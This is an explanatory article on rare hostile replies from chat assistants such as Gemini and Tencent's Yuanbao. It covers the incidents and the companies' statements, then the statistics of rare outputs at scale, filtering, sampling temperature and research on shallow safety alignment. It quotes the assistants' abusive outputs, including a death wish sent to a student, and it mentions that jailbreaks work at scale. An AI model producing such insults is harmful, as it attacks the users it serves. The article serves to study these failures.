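# Rare Hostile Replies from Chat Assistants: Scale, Sampling Temperature and Selection

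## What are rare hostile replies, and which ones are known?

A chat assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Well-known examples are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Yuanbao, from the Chinese company Tencent. People mostly use them for routine tasks such as homework, computer code, letters and greeting cards. Nearly all the replies are polite, but on rare occasions an assistant gives a hostile reply, which is an insult, threat or wish of harm aimed at a user whose request did not ask for it.

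Google and Tencent, which run the assistants in the best-documented cases, have called these replies rare, abnormal or nonsensical. Assessing those descriptions requires some understanding of how an assistant generates a reply.

### How an assistant produces a reply

Each of these assistants runs on a language model, a large statistical model of text. The model handles text in tokens, units that are a word or part of a word, and produces a reply one token at a time. At each step it takes in the conversation so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which commonly runs to a hundred thousand tokens or more. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If x stands for the conversation so far and z_i for the score of token i, then

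P(i | x) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is above zero, so the formula gives every token some probability, including tokens that would be absurd or offensive in that place. The software then picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the conversation and starts again, until it draws a special token that ends the reply. Operators can adjust the draw: a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities beforehand, and some services discard the least likely tokens altogether.

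The chance of a whole reply is the product of the chances of its tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones already in place:

P(y₁…y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁…y_(T−1))

Given a conversation, a trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible reply. These probabilities are its learned distribution. The software draws from this distribution, so a user who sends the same request twice will usually get two different replies.

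A long, fluent abusive message can be almost as likely as its first few words, because the model computes each new token from the text already in place, and text that starts as a tirade tends to continue as one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after some homework question the chance of an abusive opening is one in ten million, and the chance that the model then continues in the same tone is nine in ten. The chance of a full abusive reply is the product of the two, 0.9 in ten million.

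The model learns this distribution in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of human writing, which includes flame wars and villains' speeches as well as encyclopedias and manuals. To predict such writing well, it has to give insults a fair probability in contexts where people usually write them. Post-training then makes the model a helpful and polite assistant, typically using sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers. This greatly lowers the probability of an insult in an ordinary conversation but does not set it to exactly zero.

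Companies often add filters on top of a model's training. Google says Gemini has safety filters against disrespectful, violent or dangerous exchanges, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. So when a hostile reply reaches a Gemini user, both the training and the filters have failed to prevent it.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition excludes a lot of unpleasant output from chat assistants. The simplest exclusion is abuse that the user asked for, such as by requesting a mock insult or casting the assistant as the villain in a role-play.

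Some hostile replies are harder to classify because the user may have provoked them. Fortune (2024) reported in February that a Copilot user named Fraser had asked whether to "end it all". The reply began supportively, then said that maybe the user had nothing to live for and maybe was not a valuable person, and it ended with a devil emoji. Copilot told another user, in an exchange about emojis, "I don't care if you live or die." Both messages seem hostile, but Fortune left open whether the prompts were innocent or attempts to confuse the bot, and a prompt designed to elicit abuse is close to a request for it.

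A company can also make its assistant hostile to many people at once by releasing a new model or changing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. Microsoft had this kind of trouble in 2023, shortly after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot sent long, odd and highly personal messages in which it called itself "Sydney", an early code name, and Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations. In such an episode the release causes problems for many users, whereas a rare hostile reply appears in one conversation while the same assistant answers other people normally.

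A reply can contain swearing without being hostile. In August 2026, Graham Barlow's TechRadar article *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described a casual chat about an animated series, during which ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's behaviour. Barlow had typed "God damn" earlier but nothing stronger. The reply was coarse but not hostile, because its target was a fictional character. Barlow's colleagues had noticed the same habit, and a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about it. Several people noticed the swearing within days of each other, which looks more like a change in the product than isolated unlucky samples.

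Three cases from 2024 to 2026 fit the definition and come with both a record of the exchange and a reply from the company.

### Gemini and the Michigan student, November 2024

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework with his sister Sumedha next to him. *Incident 845* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the exchange to 13 November 2024. Reddy had sent about 20 prompts on the welfare of elderly people, according to Morales's *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, which took the count from the family's post. One was about older adults' difficulties in earning an income, according to the Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024). PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* describes the prompt that set off the reply as a question about children raised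 by their grandparents and the challenges facing elderly adults. Gemini's earlier answers had been ordinary.

The next reply was ten short sentences, none of them about the homework. It opened by addressing the reader as "human", called him, among other things, a burden on society and a drain on the earth, and ended with "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News that the message seemed very direct and scared him for more than a day.

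The evidence for this case is unusually good because Sumedha Reddy put screenshots on Reddit together with a link to the conversation on Google's own site. Gemini users can create such links, and according to Google's help pages, the linked page shows the chat as it stood when the user made the link. Anyone could therefore read the 20 or so prompts that came first. A screenshot alone would prove much less, because it can be staged. One commenter under the article by Morales described doing this by asking an assistant to correct the typos in an abusive sentence and output nothing else, then photographing the result. Pplware's *Gemini insultou estudante e pediu-lhe que morresse* mentions a verification published on 19 November 2024 that found the chat authentic.

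The link may not show everything that led to the reply. Reddit users suggested that Reddy had manipulated the chatbot, and another commenter under the same article suspected that he had given extra prompts by voice. Reddy denies inciting the reply. Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a response.

Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that Gemini's reply was one of them. It said the reply violated company policy and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reports that Google, in a statement on X, called the event "an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and said it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing the chat.

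PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* collected posts from X by users who had already opened the chat and continued it. Gemini replied to "But I don't want to" by saying that it would be best for everyone if the user did die. One poster claimed that the hostile replies came "pretty often" when the prompt ended in a stray space, and that waiting a little or switching accounts made them stop. These are social-media claims relayed by a trade publication, and the continued chats are weak evidence about the original event because the conversation already contained a death wish. But if the claim about the stray space is true and applied to the original question, Gemini's original hostile reply was a fairly likely response to one unusual string of text.

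Notebookcheck reports that Gemini offered three possible responses in the chat, two of them innocuous. If so, the abusive reply was one of three samples drawn from the same distribution for a single prompt.

### Yuanbao and the coding request, January 2026

Tencent launched Yuanbao in May 2024 and later built it into WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. The assistant runs on Tencent's Hunyuan model, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an alternative, according to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026). *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) reports that tens of millions of people use Yuanbao each day.

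The AI Incident Database's *YuanBao* page dates the first insult case to 2 January 2026. A user who went by "Jianghan" was asking for help with code, including a sticker feature that had stopped responding to double-clicks. Capital News' *AI chatbot insults user, calling request ‘stupid’ and saying ‘get lost’* reports that Yuanbao's output called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and added that anyone who wanted the feature should use a plugin. Li translates another line as "Why are you so annoying?"

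The user posted screenshots on the social network RedNote and said that his prompts had touched on nothing sensitive and contained no bad language. He also supplied a screen recording and said that the abuse had come twice within two hours, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service. He later deleted the post, but copies of the pictures and video kept circulating. Unlike in the Reddys' case, there was no public link to the conversation, so outsiders depend on his recording and on Tencent's word. Tencent confirmed the event, which it had little reason to do if its product had not produced the abuse.

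In a comment under the post, Tencent apologised and said its logs showed that the user had done nothing to cause the reply and that no employee had written it. Tencent addressed the idea of a human author because it had spread on Chinese social media. Only weeks earlier, in December, Yuanbao's chatty manner had led people to suspect that staff were typing its answers. Tencent described the reply as an abnormal, low-probability model output and promised an internal review. An industry analyst whom Li cites guessed that the model might have absorbed abusive remarks from programmers' notes along with the code in its training data. The guess fits the setting, and the translated lines resemble an irritated programmer answering a beginner, but the analyst was speculating.

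### Yuanbao and the New Year greeting, February 2026

Six weeks later, on 16 February 2026 (Chinese New Year's Eve), Yuanbao produced another hostile reply, to a man in Xi'an surnamed Xiang who was using the app to make a greeting picture. The fullest account is in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *騰訊AI再罵人！男設計拜年圖片 5次修改不滿意被嗆「你X個X」*. Xiang gave about five instructions and said that none contained a forbidden word or leading phrase. The early pictures were poor but harmless. Then Yuanbao gave the man in his photo an explosive hairstyle, and Xiang complained, roughly, "what on earth is this design". The next picture kept the hair but replaced the wishes for a happy new year and a smooth career with a four-character obscenity, which TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) renders as "Your mom [expletive]".

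Accounts differ on Xiang's complaint, which is the only fact that bears on whether he provoked the reply. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) omits the complaint and describes Xiang only as revising a request. The Korean reporter 김 (Kim), writing for Dong-A Ilbo, identifies the man as a lawyer who wanted a picture to suit his profession and describes the complaint as a strong rebuke. The case fits the definition in any of these versions, because an annoyed remark about a haircut is not a request for an insult.

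In this case, unlike the other two, the insult appeared as lettering inside a picture. Tencent did not say which part of Yuanbao chose the words. A language model may have written a new caption and passed it to an image generator, or the image generator may have produced the characters itself. The token-by-token account given earlier covers the first possibility but may not cover the second.

Xiang posted the story online, and on 24 February Yuanbao's official account apologised in a comment beneath it. Kim reports that Xiang objected that he could not tell whether a person or the AI had written the apology. etnet's *【ＡＩ】騰訊元寶致歉拜年海報現「粗口」* (2026) quotes Tencent's explanation in Chinese, which was that the model had produced an abnormal output while processing context over several turns of dialogue. Tencent added that it had urgently corrected the problem. The incident came at a busy time for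 Yuanbao. Kim puts Tencent's holiday marketing for the app at about one billion yuan, and the campaign took it to first place in the download rankings.

### Is "rare" an explanation?

The four statements differ more than the headlines suggested.

| Statement | Reported by | Description of the output | What the company ruled out | Cause it named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, to the press, November 2024 | CBS News | "Non-sensical", against policy | Nothing | Language models sometimes do this |
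| Google, on X, November 2024 | Tom's Guide | Isolated, specific to one conversation | A wider problem, on first appearance | None; investigation under way |
| Tencent, January 2026 | etnet | Low-probability abnormal output | The user's actions; a human author | None |
| Tencent, February 2026 | etnet | Abnormal output | Nothing | Handling of context over several turns |

"Non-sensical" is the weakest of these descriptions. The message to Reddy was grammatical and coherent, and it was senseless only because it had nothing to do with his question. "Abnormal" means only that the output was unusual, which the user already knew. Only Tencent's February statement names a process that might have gone wrong, and it doesn't explain how confusion over context would produce an obscenity about somebody's mother. The January statement promised a review, but a different kind of insult followed within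 seven weeks. Either the review had not found the cause or the two cases had separate causes.

The remaining claim, that hostile replies are rare, is about the per-reply rate p, the share of all replies in a deployment that are hostile. None of the four statements includes a value for p, the number of replies behind it or a count of similar outputs in the logs. Hostile replies may well be rare, given how few cases are public, but a case only becomes public if the user notices it, keeps a record and finds an audience. In its guidelines for Gemini, as paraphrased by Pplware, Google acknowledges that language models can break the rules and attributes this to the probabilistic nature of the technology and the enormous variety of conversations.

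Those two reasons describe different mechanisms. Under the probabilistic one, the student's conversation was like millions of others, each with a minute chance of abuse, and with enough replies somebody was going to receive it. Rerunning the same conversation ten thousand times would return homework help every time. Under the other, the conversation was unusual. Something in its wording, length or formatting had moved the model into a state where abuse was likely, and rerunning it would often produce abuse again. Both mechanisms produce a low p across the deployment, and the user may be entirely blameless in both, so a small number of complaints or a clean log is not enough to distinguish them.

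Engineers can in principle find and remove a trigger, but a bad draw calls for lowering the chance of abuse everywhere or filtering the final replies better. Tencent's February statement reported an urgent correction but did not mention any trigger or describe what the company had changed. Users' posts give some hints of triggers, chiefly the stray space in the Gemini chat and the Yuanbao user's claim of two insults in two hours, which would be unlikely if every reply carried the same tiny, independent risk. The companies have the exact conversations and model versions and could rerun them. Tencent's check of its logs could establish that the user had typed nothing improper and that no employee had answered him, but not how often the same conversation would end the same way if started again.

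## How does a tiny probability turn into regular incidents?

Even without a published rate, outsiders can calculate how many hostile replies any assumed rate would produce. They need only the rate per reply, p, and the number of replies, N. If N is large enough, a company can truthfully call a hostile reply extremely unlikely and still have to apologise for such replies twice in two months.

### The expected count and the chance of at least one

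Take all the replies an assistant gives in a day, and score each one 1 if it is hostile and 0 if it is not. The average score is p, and the total score is the number of hostile replies. Averages add up, so the number to expect in a day is

expected count = N × p

If an assistant sends a million replies a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile, it will send one hostile reply a day on average. A particular day may have none or several.

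The chance that a day brings at least one hostile reply is a different quantity. A single reply is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the replies are independent, so that one turning out badly tells you nothing about the next, the chance that all N are harmless is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one hostile reply is whatever remains:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, which gives a handier form:

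P(at least one) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

With 2 billion replies and a rate of one in a billion, the approximation shifts the exponent by about a billionth, so the error is negligible.

Both quantities depend on the product Np, and while Np is small they nearly agree. At Np = 0.01 the chance of at least one is 0.995%. At Np = 1 the expected count is one, but the chance of at least one is only 63%. The Poisson distribution explains the gap. It describes how often each count turns up when a great many independent events each have a tiny probability:

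P(exactly k) ≈ e^(−Np) × (Np)^k / k!

When hostile replies average one a day (Np = 1), about 37% of days have none, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

The expected number of incidents is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does so in a footnote. It supposes a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and correctly concludes that the model would on average produce at least one harmful output a day. But the formula it gives, in this section's symbols, is 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ Np = 1. The left-hand side is the chance of at least one harmful output, which is 0.63 in this example, and the approximation holds only when Np is well below one. With two million queries, it would give a probability of 2. The error doesn't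 affect the paper's method, which doesn't rely on the footnote.

### How many replies there are

The best public figures for N are for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, gives exact counts of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The daily average was 451 million in late June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later, excluding business and education accounts. OpenAI also told Axios in 2025 that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. Since a message normally gets one reply, these counts can stand in for N.

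More recent figures mostly count users. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late September 2026. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a similar number from a press briefing around the start of December. The message total seems to have had no comparable update, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* (2026) still used the July 2025 figure of 2.5 billion.

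In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send roughly 4.4 billion messages a day. The real figure could be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. It could also be lower, because ChatGPT had just gained 200 million users in two months and newcomers send less.

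User counts are hard to compare across companies. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached a billion users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) describes these as monthly users, which includes people who opened the app only once in the month. Neither article gives the number of messages. A billion-user figure that OpenAI announced earlier in 2026 covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, CTV News reported.

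Two billion replies a day is therefore a cautious round number for the largest assistant.

### What each rate would produce

The table applies that number to rates from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion, none of which is a measurement. The last column is for an average user, who sends 26 messages a week and gets about 1,340 replies a year.

| Per-reply rate p | Hostile replies per day | Hostile replies per year | Chance of at least one on a given day | Chance that an average user gets one within a year |
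|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 7.3 million | Practically 100% | 1 in 75 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,000 | 730,000 | Practically 100% | 1 in 750 |
| 1 in 10 million | 200 | 73,000 | Practically 100% | 1 in 7,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 20 | 7,300 | Practically 100% | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 | 730 | 86% | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.2 | 73 | 18% | 1 in 7.5 million |

At one in a billion, the assistant would produce two hostile replies a day on average. By the Poisson formula, about 49 days a year would have none and about 19 would have five or more, even if nothing in the product changed. The yearly total is more predictable. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, here about 27, so roughly 95% of years would have between 676 and 784 hostile replies. At this volume, averaging one hostile reply a year would require p to be one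 in 730 billion.

The same calculation works for a single kind of output, such as images. ChatGPT users create 1.5 billion images a week, according to Free Press Journal. If one in a billion contained a written insult, as Yuanbao's New Year greeting did, there would be about 78 such images a year.

An individual user would almost never see a hostile reply. At a rate of one in a billion, the average user's chance of getting one within a year is 1,340 in a billion, or roughly one in 750,000. Over fifty years, the chance would rise to about one in 15,000. For someone who sends a hundred messages a day, it is about one in 27,000 a year. A reviewer who tries the assistant for a month will almost certainly see no hostile replies.

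The two views are compatible because the small personal risk applies to so many people. At an annual risk of 1,340 in a billion per user, the 700 million users of July 2025 would receive about 940 hostile replies a year, or between two and three a day. A user can therefore go years of daily use without a rude reply while the company finds a new case in its logs most days.

### When replies are not independent

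Averages add up even when events are closely linked, so the expected number of hostile replies is the sum of each reply's chance of being hostile. That sum is Np, where N is the number of replies and p is their average chance, even if nearly all the risk is in a few odd conversations.

The formula for the chance of at least one hostile reply assumes that replies are independent, because it multiplies the probabilities together. This is a fair assumption across different users of a fixed version of an assistant, since the software makes a fresh random draw for each reply. It is less reasonable within a conversation, where a hostile reply stays in the text that the model continues. It also fails across releases, because a change to the model, the system prompt or the filters can change the chance of a hostile reply for everyone at once.

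Suppose that p, the probability that a reply is hostile, is one in a billion all year except for one hour, when a faulty update raises it to one in 100,000. That hour's traffic, about 83 million replies, would contain about 830 hostile ones, more than the rest of the year combined. The average rate for the year would be a little over two in a billion. Someone using that average would get the yearly total right, but would expect about four hostile replies every day and a 99% chance of at least one, when the correct figures for an ordinary day are two and 86%.

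Microsoft's trouble with Bing in 2023 was a burst of this general kind. A company can look for such bursts by comparing the variance of its daily counts with their mean. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. In the invented year above, the mean is about 4.3 a day and the variance is about 1,900. A variance so far above the mean suggests a common cause, which engineers can look for in the release history. This works only if the company counts hostile replies consistently.

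### What a filter changes

Where a company filters replies, let p stand for the rate at which the model writes hostile ones, and let m be the fraction of those that the filter misses. The expected number that reach users is then

expected count = N × p × m

At 2 billion replies a day, a model that writes one hostile reply in 10 million would produce 200 hostile replies daily. A filter that catches 99% of them has a miss rate of m = 0.01 and lets through two. Users would see the same number from an unfiltered model that wrote hostile replies a hundred times less often.

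The miss rate m should be measured on the hostile replies the model actually writes. A filter might catch 99% of a collection of typical insults but do much worse on the unusual ones that come up in use. Suppose a tenth of the hostile replies are words inside images, which the filter can't read. Even if it catches 99% of the rest, m is about 0.11, and about 22 hostile replies a day get through, nearly all of them in images. A second filter helps less if it tends to miss the same replies. Two filters that each miss 1% together miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent.

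A company could make the filter stricter, but it would then block mostly harmless replies because there are so many of them. If the filter wrongly blocks one harmless reply in 10,000, it stops 200,000 good replies a day to catch about 198 hostile ones, a ratio of roughly a thousand to one. A block may do the user little harm if the software draws another reply. If it ends the conversation, users will notice the false alarms far more than the insults.

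### Why growth works against the company

When N grows, a company has to reduce p × m by the same factor to keep the number of incidents steady. ChatGPT's consumer messages grew 5.8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025, so the rate of hostile replies reaching users would have had to fall by 83% to keep the count the same.

If the rate had instead stayed at one in a billion, the expected count would have risen from 0.45 a day to 2.6, and the chance of at least one incident on a given day from 36% to 93%. Incidents would have become nearly daily, although each reply was as safe as before. A rise in complaints is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has become nastier, unless we also know how N has changed.

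Every message is another chance for a hostile reply, so the number of users is an imperfect guide to how many incidents to expect. According to IT之家's list of OpenAI's announcements, ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to about 700 million in July 2025, a 3.5-fold rise. Messages grew 5.8-fold over roughly the same period, as people also sent more messages each.

### What a clean test can show

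The sum also runs backwards, from a count to a limit on p. Suppose that testers collect n replies and find no hostile ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). Setting this equal to 5% gives np = 3.0, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So a clean test of n replies supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that

p < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if p were 3/n or higher, a test with no hostile replies would happen at most one time in twenty. The true rate may be far below 3/n. The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the testers recognise hostile replies.

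If a test of n replies contains no hostile ones, the limit on p still allows up to 3N/n hostile replies a day, where N is the daily traffic. Ten thousand clean replies put p below 3 in 10,000, which at 2 billion replies a day allows as many as 600,000 hostile ones. Lowering the limit to one hostile reply a day would take a test three times as large as the day's traffic.

Real tests are nowhere near that. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that evaluations might cover thousands of examples while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. Its example is a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training, that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after about a million in real use. The users in the hostile-reply cases were not trying to get a bad output, as jailbreakers are, but the arithmetic is the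 same. In July 2025 ChatGPT received about 30,000 messages a second, so a test of 5,000 examples equals about a sixth of a second of traffic.

Angell and colleagues ran a far larger experiment. They took 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's bank details, and sampled 10,000 replies to each from five small open models. An automated judge scored the replies. That makes 3.13 million replies per model, or under two minutes of ChatGPT's traffic. When the models took the most likely token at every step, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random draws per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3, the most cautious model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The chance of at least one harmful answer grows with repeated draws, as the formula predicts. However,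 these answers gave harmful help that the prompts requested, so they are not direct evidence about insults that people did not ask for.

Even the clean results in that experiment don't rule out harmful answers at scale. Olmo 3 gave no harmful answer to about 82% of the requests in 10,000 tries each. By the rule of three, the elicitation probability of each of those requests, meaning the chance that a single draw from a prompt produces such an output, is below three in 10,000. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 would produce no harmful answer in 10,000 tries about nine times out of ten. If a million people then sent it, about ten would get a harmful answer.

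Setting an upper limit of one in a billion on the rate of hostile replies across a whole deployment would require three billion replies without a single case. At its July 2025 volume, OpenAI would have had to check every consumer reply for about 28 hours without finding one.

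## What does sampling temperature do to the odds of a hostile reply?

The per-reply rate p depends on both the probabilities a model has learned and how the software samples from them. Lowering the temperature requires no retraining and makes unlikely words far less likely. How much it lowers p depends on how unlikely the hostile replies were in the conversations that produced them.

### The effect on a single token

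The model gives every token i a score z_i. Before the software converts the scores into probabilities, it divides each of them by the temperature T:

P_T(i | x) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, dividing the scores by the temperature changes nothing, so the software samples from the learned distribution. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and favours the highest-scoring tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes low-scoring tokens more likely.

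To see how large the effect is, compare an unlikely token with the likeliest one. Let r be the ratio of their probabilities at T = 1. The sum at the bottom of the formula is the same for both tokens and cancels out, which leaves r = exp(z_i − z_top). At any other temperature the ratio becomes

exp((z_i − z_top) / T) = r^(1/T)

Suppose that, at some point in a polite reply, an insulting word is 100,000 times less likely than the most likely word when the temperature is 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the ratio falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 7 in 100 million. At 1.3, it rises to about 1.4 in 10,000. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 therefore makes the insult about 2,000 times more likely relative to the most likely word.

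| Ratio to the likeliest token at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.7 | At T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 7,000 |

Temperature has a larger effect on rarer tokens. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 makes a one-in-ten alternative less than three times rarer, but a one-in-100,000 alternative about 140 times rarer.

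High temperatures raise the chance of every unlikely token, and a vocabulary contains many of them. In an extreme, invented case, the most likely token has a 90% chance at T = 1, and 100,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. At T = 0.7 the others together have a 0.03% chance. At T = 1.3 they have a 72% chance, so most draws produce a random token. A very high temperature therefore mostly produces nonsense, which is too disordered to read as a threat.

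### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

Operators can also remove unlikely tokens before the draw. With top-k truncation, the software keeps the k most likely tokens, for instance 40, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With top-p truncation, it adds tokens from the most likely down until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and drops the rest. (This p is unrelated to the per-reply rate.) According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its Claude models typically use a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999 to avoid nonsensical outputs.

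Dropping a token sets its probability to exactly zero, which no temperature above zero can do. The one-in-100,000 insult is dropped when only a few continuations make sense, because the tokens ranked above it reach the threshold without it, but it may survive when the model spreads its probability over thousands of possible words. With a threshold of 0.99, the dropped tokens together hold at most 1% of the probability, so a token with a chance above 1% always stays in.

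However, the software applies the cut to one token at a time, regardless of where the text is heading. Suppose that a reply could move from homework help to abuse in four words, each with a 2% chance given the words before it. All four words survive the cut. The chance of drawing all four is one in 6.25 million, so if every conversation allowed such a sequence, an assistant sending two billion replies a day would produce it about 320 times a day. Truncation can rule out a sudden swear word in the middle of a polite sentence, but it can't guarantee that hostile replies never happen.

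### From one word to a whole insult

Sixty independent stray draws would not produce a grammatical message of about 60 words like the one Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy in 2024. If each word had a chance of one in ten, which is generous, the chance of the whole message would be one in 10^60. An assistant sending two billion replies a day would need more than 10^48 years, on average, to produce it once.

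By the chain rule, a long insult can turn up in practice only if most of its words are fairly likely given the words before them. An unlikely opening has to come first and make the rest likely. In the invented homework example, the opening has a one-in-ten-million chance, and an abusive continuation then has a nine-in-ten chance. The second figure covers all abusive continuations together, and any exact wording is much less likely because there are many ways to phrase a tirade.

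Temperature changes the chance of an abusive opening far more than the chance that the abuse continues. If the continuation is simplified to a single choice between abuse and recovery, with a 90% chance of abuse at T = 1, then at T = 0.7 the chance of continued abuse rises to 96%, while the chance of an abusive opening falls to one in ten billion. At T = 1.3, the chance of continued abuse falls to 84%, while the chance of an abusive opening rises to about four in a million. If all of two billion daily replies carried this risk, users would receive about 180 hostile replies a day at T = 1, about 7,000 a day at T = 1.3 and about one every five days at T = 0.7.

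By these numbers, a modest cut in temperature would prevent nearly all hostile replies, but only if abuse is very unlikely in every conversation. Most hostile replies might instead come from a few unusual conversations in which the model already has a substantial chance of opening with abuse. If that chance is 30% at T = 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 only reduces it to 23%. If it is 60%, the same change raises it to 64%, because lowering the temperature makes the most likely opening even more likely. A company that lowered the temperature and saw no drop in hostile replies would have reason to look for triggers in the conversations.

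### Why the opening matters so much

Research on refusals suggests that training, too, acts mostly on the opening of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues measured how far the models' probabilities differed at each position in a reply, and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens. They also found that making a model without safety training more likely to begin with a simple refusal phrase made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

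Later papers have tried to explain why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) starts with the training examples, which usually put a refusal in the first words because human writers do. Training methods also penalise large departures from the original model, to keep it useful, and this favours changes in a few places. The first few tokens are the most efficient place for those changes because they steer the rest of the reply.

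*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training on the later words of a refusal teaches a model little. The model tends to continue a text the way it started, so once a reply has begun as a refusal, the rest is already probable. Its behaviour deep into a reply therefore stays largely as it was before training.

Newer methods are meant to extend the effect of training further into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state carries a clear signal of harmful text even late in a reply, but that this signal can be read mainly at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Inserting that marker partway through a reply made refusals stronger. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow. It tests a design in which the model assesses a request before committing to an answer.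 The effect of training then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

These papers are about declining harmful requests, and models may not learn politeness in the same way. If they do, post-training makes an abusive opening very rare but changes the words that would follow one much less, which would help explain why the known insults are so fluent. The Copilot reply to the user named Fraser fits this account less well because it began supportively and turned hostile later. The unlikely step can therefore also come in the middle of a reply.

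### An experiment with refusals

The closest direct measurement of how temperature affects safety behaviour comes from Larsen (2026), *The Instability of Safety*, which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in October 2026. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard test collections to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new sample. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

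Larsen counted a request as flipped if the label changed at least once among the five seeds. The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped at each temperature.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |

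Higher temperatures made the outcome depend more on chance in every model, although Qwen 3 levelled off early. They did not make the models more harmful overall. In the analysis of all four models, the share of fully compliant replies was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that higher temperatures may produce less coherent text that never properly engages with the request, which would not make the models safer. A second possible reason, based on the formula, is that if compliance was the likelier outcome for some requests, a higher temperature would make refusal more likely for them, so flips can go in both directions.

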